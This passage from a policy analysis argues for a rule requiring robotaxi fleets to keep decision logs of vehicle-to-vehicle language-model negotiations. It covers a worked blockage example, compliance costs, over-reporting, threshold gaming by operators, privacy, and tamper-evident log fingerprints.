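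| First attempts to move it | Remote assistance | Remote assistance |
| How it left the lane | Remote driver | Remote driver |
| Blocked emergency vehicle or station | No | No |
| Interfered with emergency scene | No | No |
| Stopped on rail tracks | No | No |
| Several vehicles stuck within 50 meters | **No** | **No** |

Every answer is correct. The report would be due on December 31, almost three months later. An analyst who compared times and coordinates could guess that the two stops were connected, but would find no mention of A, B, a negotiation or a message. The car that sent the late message does not appear in the report.

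Under the proposed rule, the company would file one report by mid-November. How much it could explain would depend on the log:

| Field | With a decision log | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | A, B, C and D negotiated, and C and D stopped | C and D stopped, with A and B nearby |
| Trigger | Two stops of nine minutes during an unfinished negotiation | Two stops of nine minutes during a request for help |
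| Distance between stopped cars | 80 meters | 80 meters |
| Message from B to C | Sent at 17:42:10.2, received at 17:42:12.6 | No record |
| C's response | Software discarded the message before the model saw it | Unknown |
| Reasoning text | None written | Unknown |
| Cause | Late message | Not determinable: messages not recorded |
| Negotiations that month | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Repair | Make C ask again when a message expires | None identified |

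The company can count negotiations without keeping their contents, so the totals are the same in both versions. Even without a log, the report links the two stops and shows the regulator that records are missing. That is better than two separate entries, but it doesn't show engineers what to repair.

With the log, engineers would find that the language model had made no mistake, which might save them weeks of needless retraining. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the delay was a contextual factor, and the code that discarded the message without requesting another was a system factor. Engineers could test this by replaying C's part with the message arriving on time. If C drove on in all 200 replays, they could be about 95 percent confident that it would fail to drive on less than 1.5 percent of the time.

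### Cost and over-reporting

The main cost to companies would be staff time for reviewing events, the burden that led the DMV to drop written accounts of hard braking. The fleet rule avoids most of this work because software fills in the times, places and counts, and engineers investigate only the fleet events. If a month had six events and each took two days of work, an operator would need twelve working days, which a large robotaxi company could easily afford.

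A start-up with five test cars would find the rule harder to meet, because it would need the same logging software as a fleet of thousands. Companies got 120 days to prepare for the simpler reports of 2026, which California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) justified as time to set up reporting processes. They should get longer for this rule, and a year would be reasonable for software that has to work across three companies.

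Over-reporting is a more serious objection because it helped end the disengagement reports. A two-minute limit would include some cars stuck in ordinary congestion while they waited for an answer. Companies could label these stops as traffic delays if they reported how many they had labeled and the auditor could check a sample, two safeguards that the disengagement reports lacked. If the first year's data showed that nearly all two-minute stops were harmless, the regulator could raise the limit.

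Companies may also try to stay just below any fixed limit. Remote assistants might learn to move every car after 115 seconds, whether or not it was safe. Companies should therefore report each month how many stops lasted 30 to 60 seconds, one to two minutes, two to five minutes, and longer. These four extra numbers would reveal a sudden increase in stops just under two minutes.

### Trade secrets and privacy

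To protect trade secrets, the public file could leave out prompts and message formats, which only the regulator would see. For example, it could include the 2.4 seconds that B's message took to arrive but not its wording. The timing, duration and location of a blockage on a public street should never be confidential. Under this compromise, however, outside researchers could not check how a company had classified its failures and would have to rely on the auditor.

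Privacy is harder to protect, because the logs would show where passengers went and who was on the street. The California DMV's present rule offers limited help, because it covers only personal information that is "not necessary for the safe operation of the vehicle". Companies must disclose or anonymize such information when their vehicles collect it, but a company could argue that all its camera images were necessary.

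The fleet rule would need privacy limits. Companies could replace passengers' names and account numbers with codes, and blur faces before images left their premises. The public file could round locations to about 100 meters. The most important protection would be deleting images from uneventful driving within 24 hours. Otherwise thousands of cars would build up a six-month visual record of a city, which police and lawyers would soon request.

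### The incentive to keep no logs

Keeping a full log may give a company's opponents proof that it was at fault. Without a log, the company can truthfully report that the cause is "not determinable". Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability already discourages companies from documenting and sharing incidents. A rule that only required companies to hand over existing records would discourage documentation further, because the companies with the most thorough records would face the greatest legal risk.

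The rule has to leave an operator worse off for keeping no log than for keeping one that helps injured people sue it. Suppose that injured people would win 60 percent of their lawsuits against an operator with the log and 30 percent without it, and that each loss costs the operator $2 million. Keeping no log would save the operator an average of $600,000 per lawsuit (0.3 × $2 million). A $100,000 fine would not outweigh that saving, but the loss of its permit probably would.

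Failure to keep the required records should be a violation even if no crash follows and nobody can show what the records contained. If records were missing without a good reason, the regulator could also assume that the fleet's own system had caused the event and list that as the cause in its published report. The company could rebut the assumption with other evidence. These penalties would be unfair to an operator that lost data in a fire or a severe crash, so the rule would have to excuse losses that the operator could not reasonably have prevented.

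Messages would be hard to delete secretly if several parties held copies. In the four-car example, B's log would show the message B sent even if C's log was empty, and an outside supplier would have its own record of what its model received. A single company that ran everything could still delete all the copies. The deletion would be detectable if the company had to send the regulator a daily digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The regulator would not see the logs' contents, but if the company later removed a message, the logs would no longer match the fingerprint.

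Legal protection could encourage companies to report failures honestly. US law bars the use of accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, in lawsuits for damages. California's legislature could similarly protect a company's written analysis of a fleet failure while leaving the raw log available to the courts. Engineers could then write frankly about what went wrong, and injured people would still have the evidence they needed. Companies would prefer to have the raw log protected too, but then someone hit by a robotaxi would be unable to prove how the cars had coordinated.
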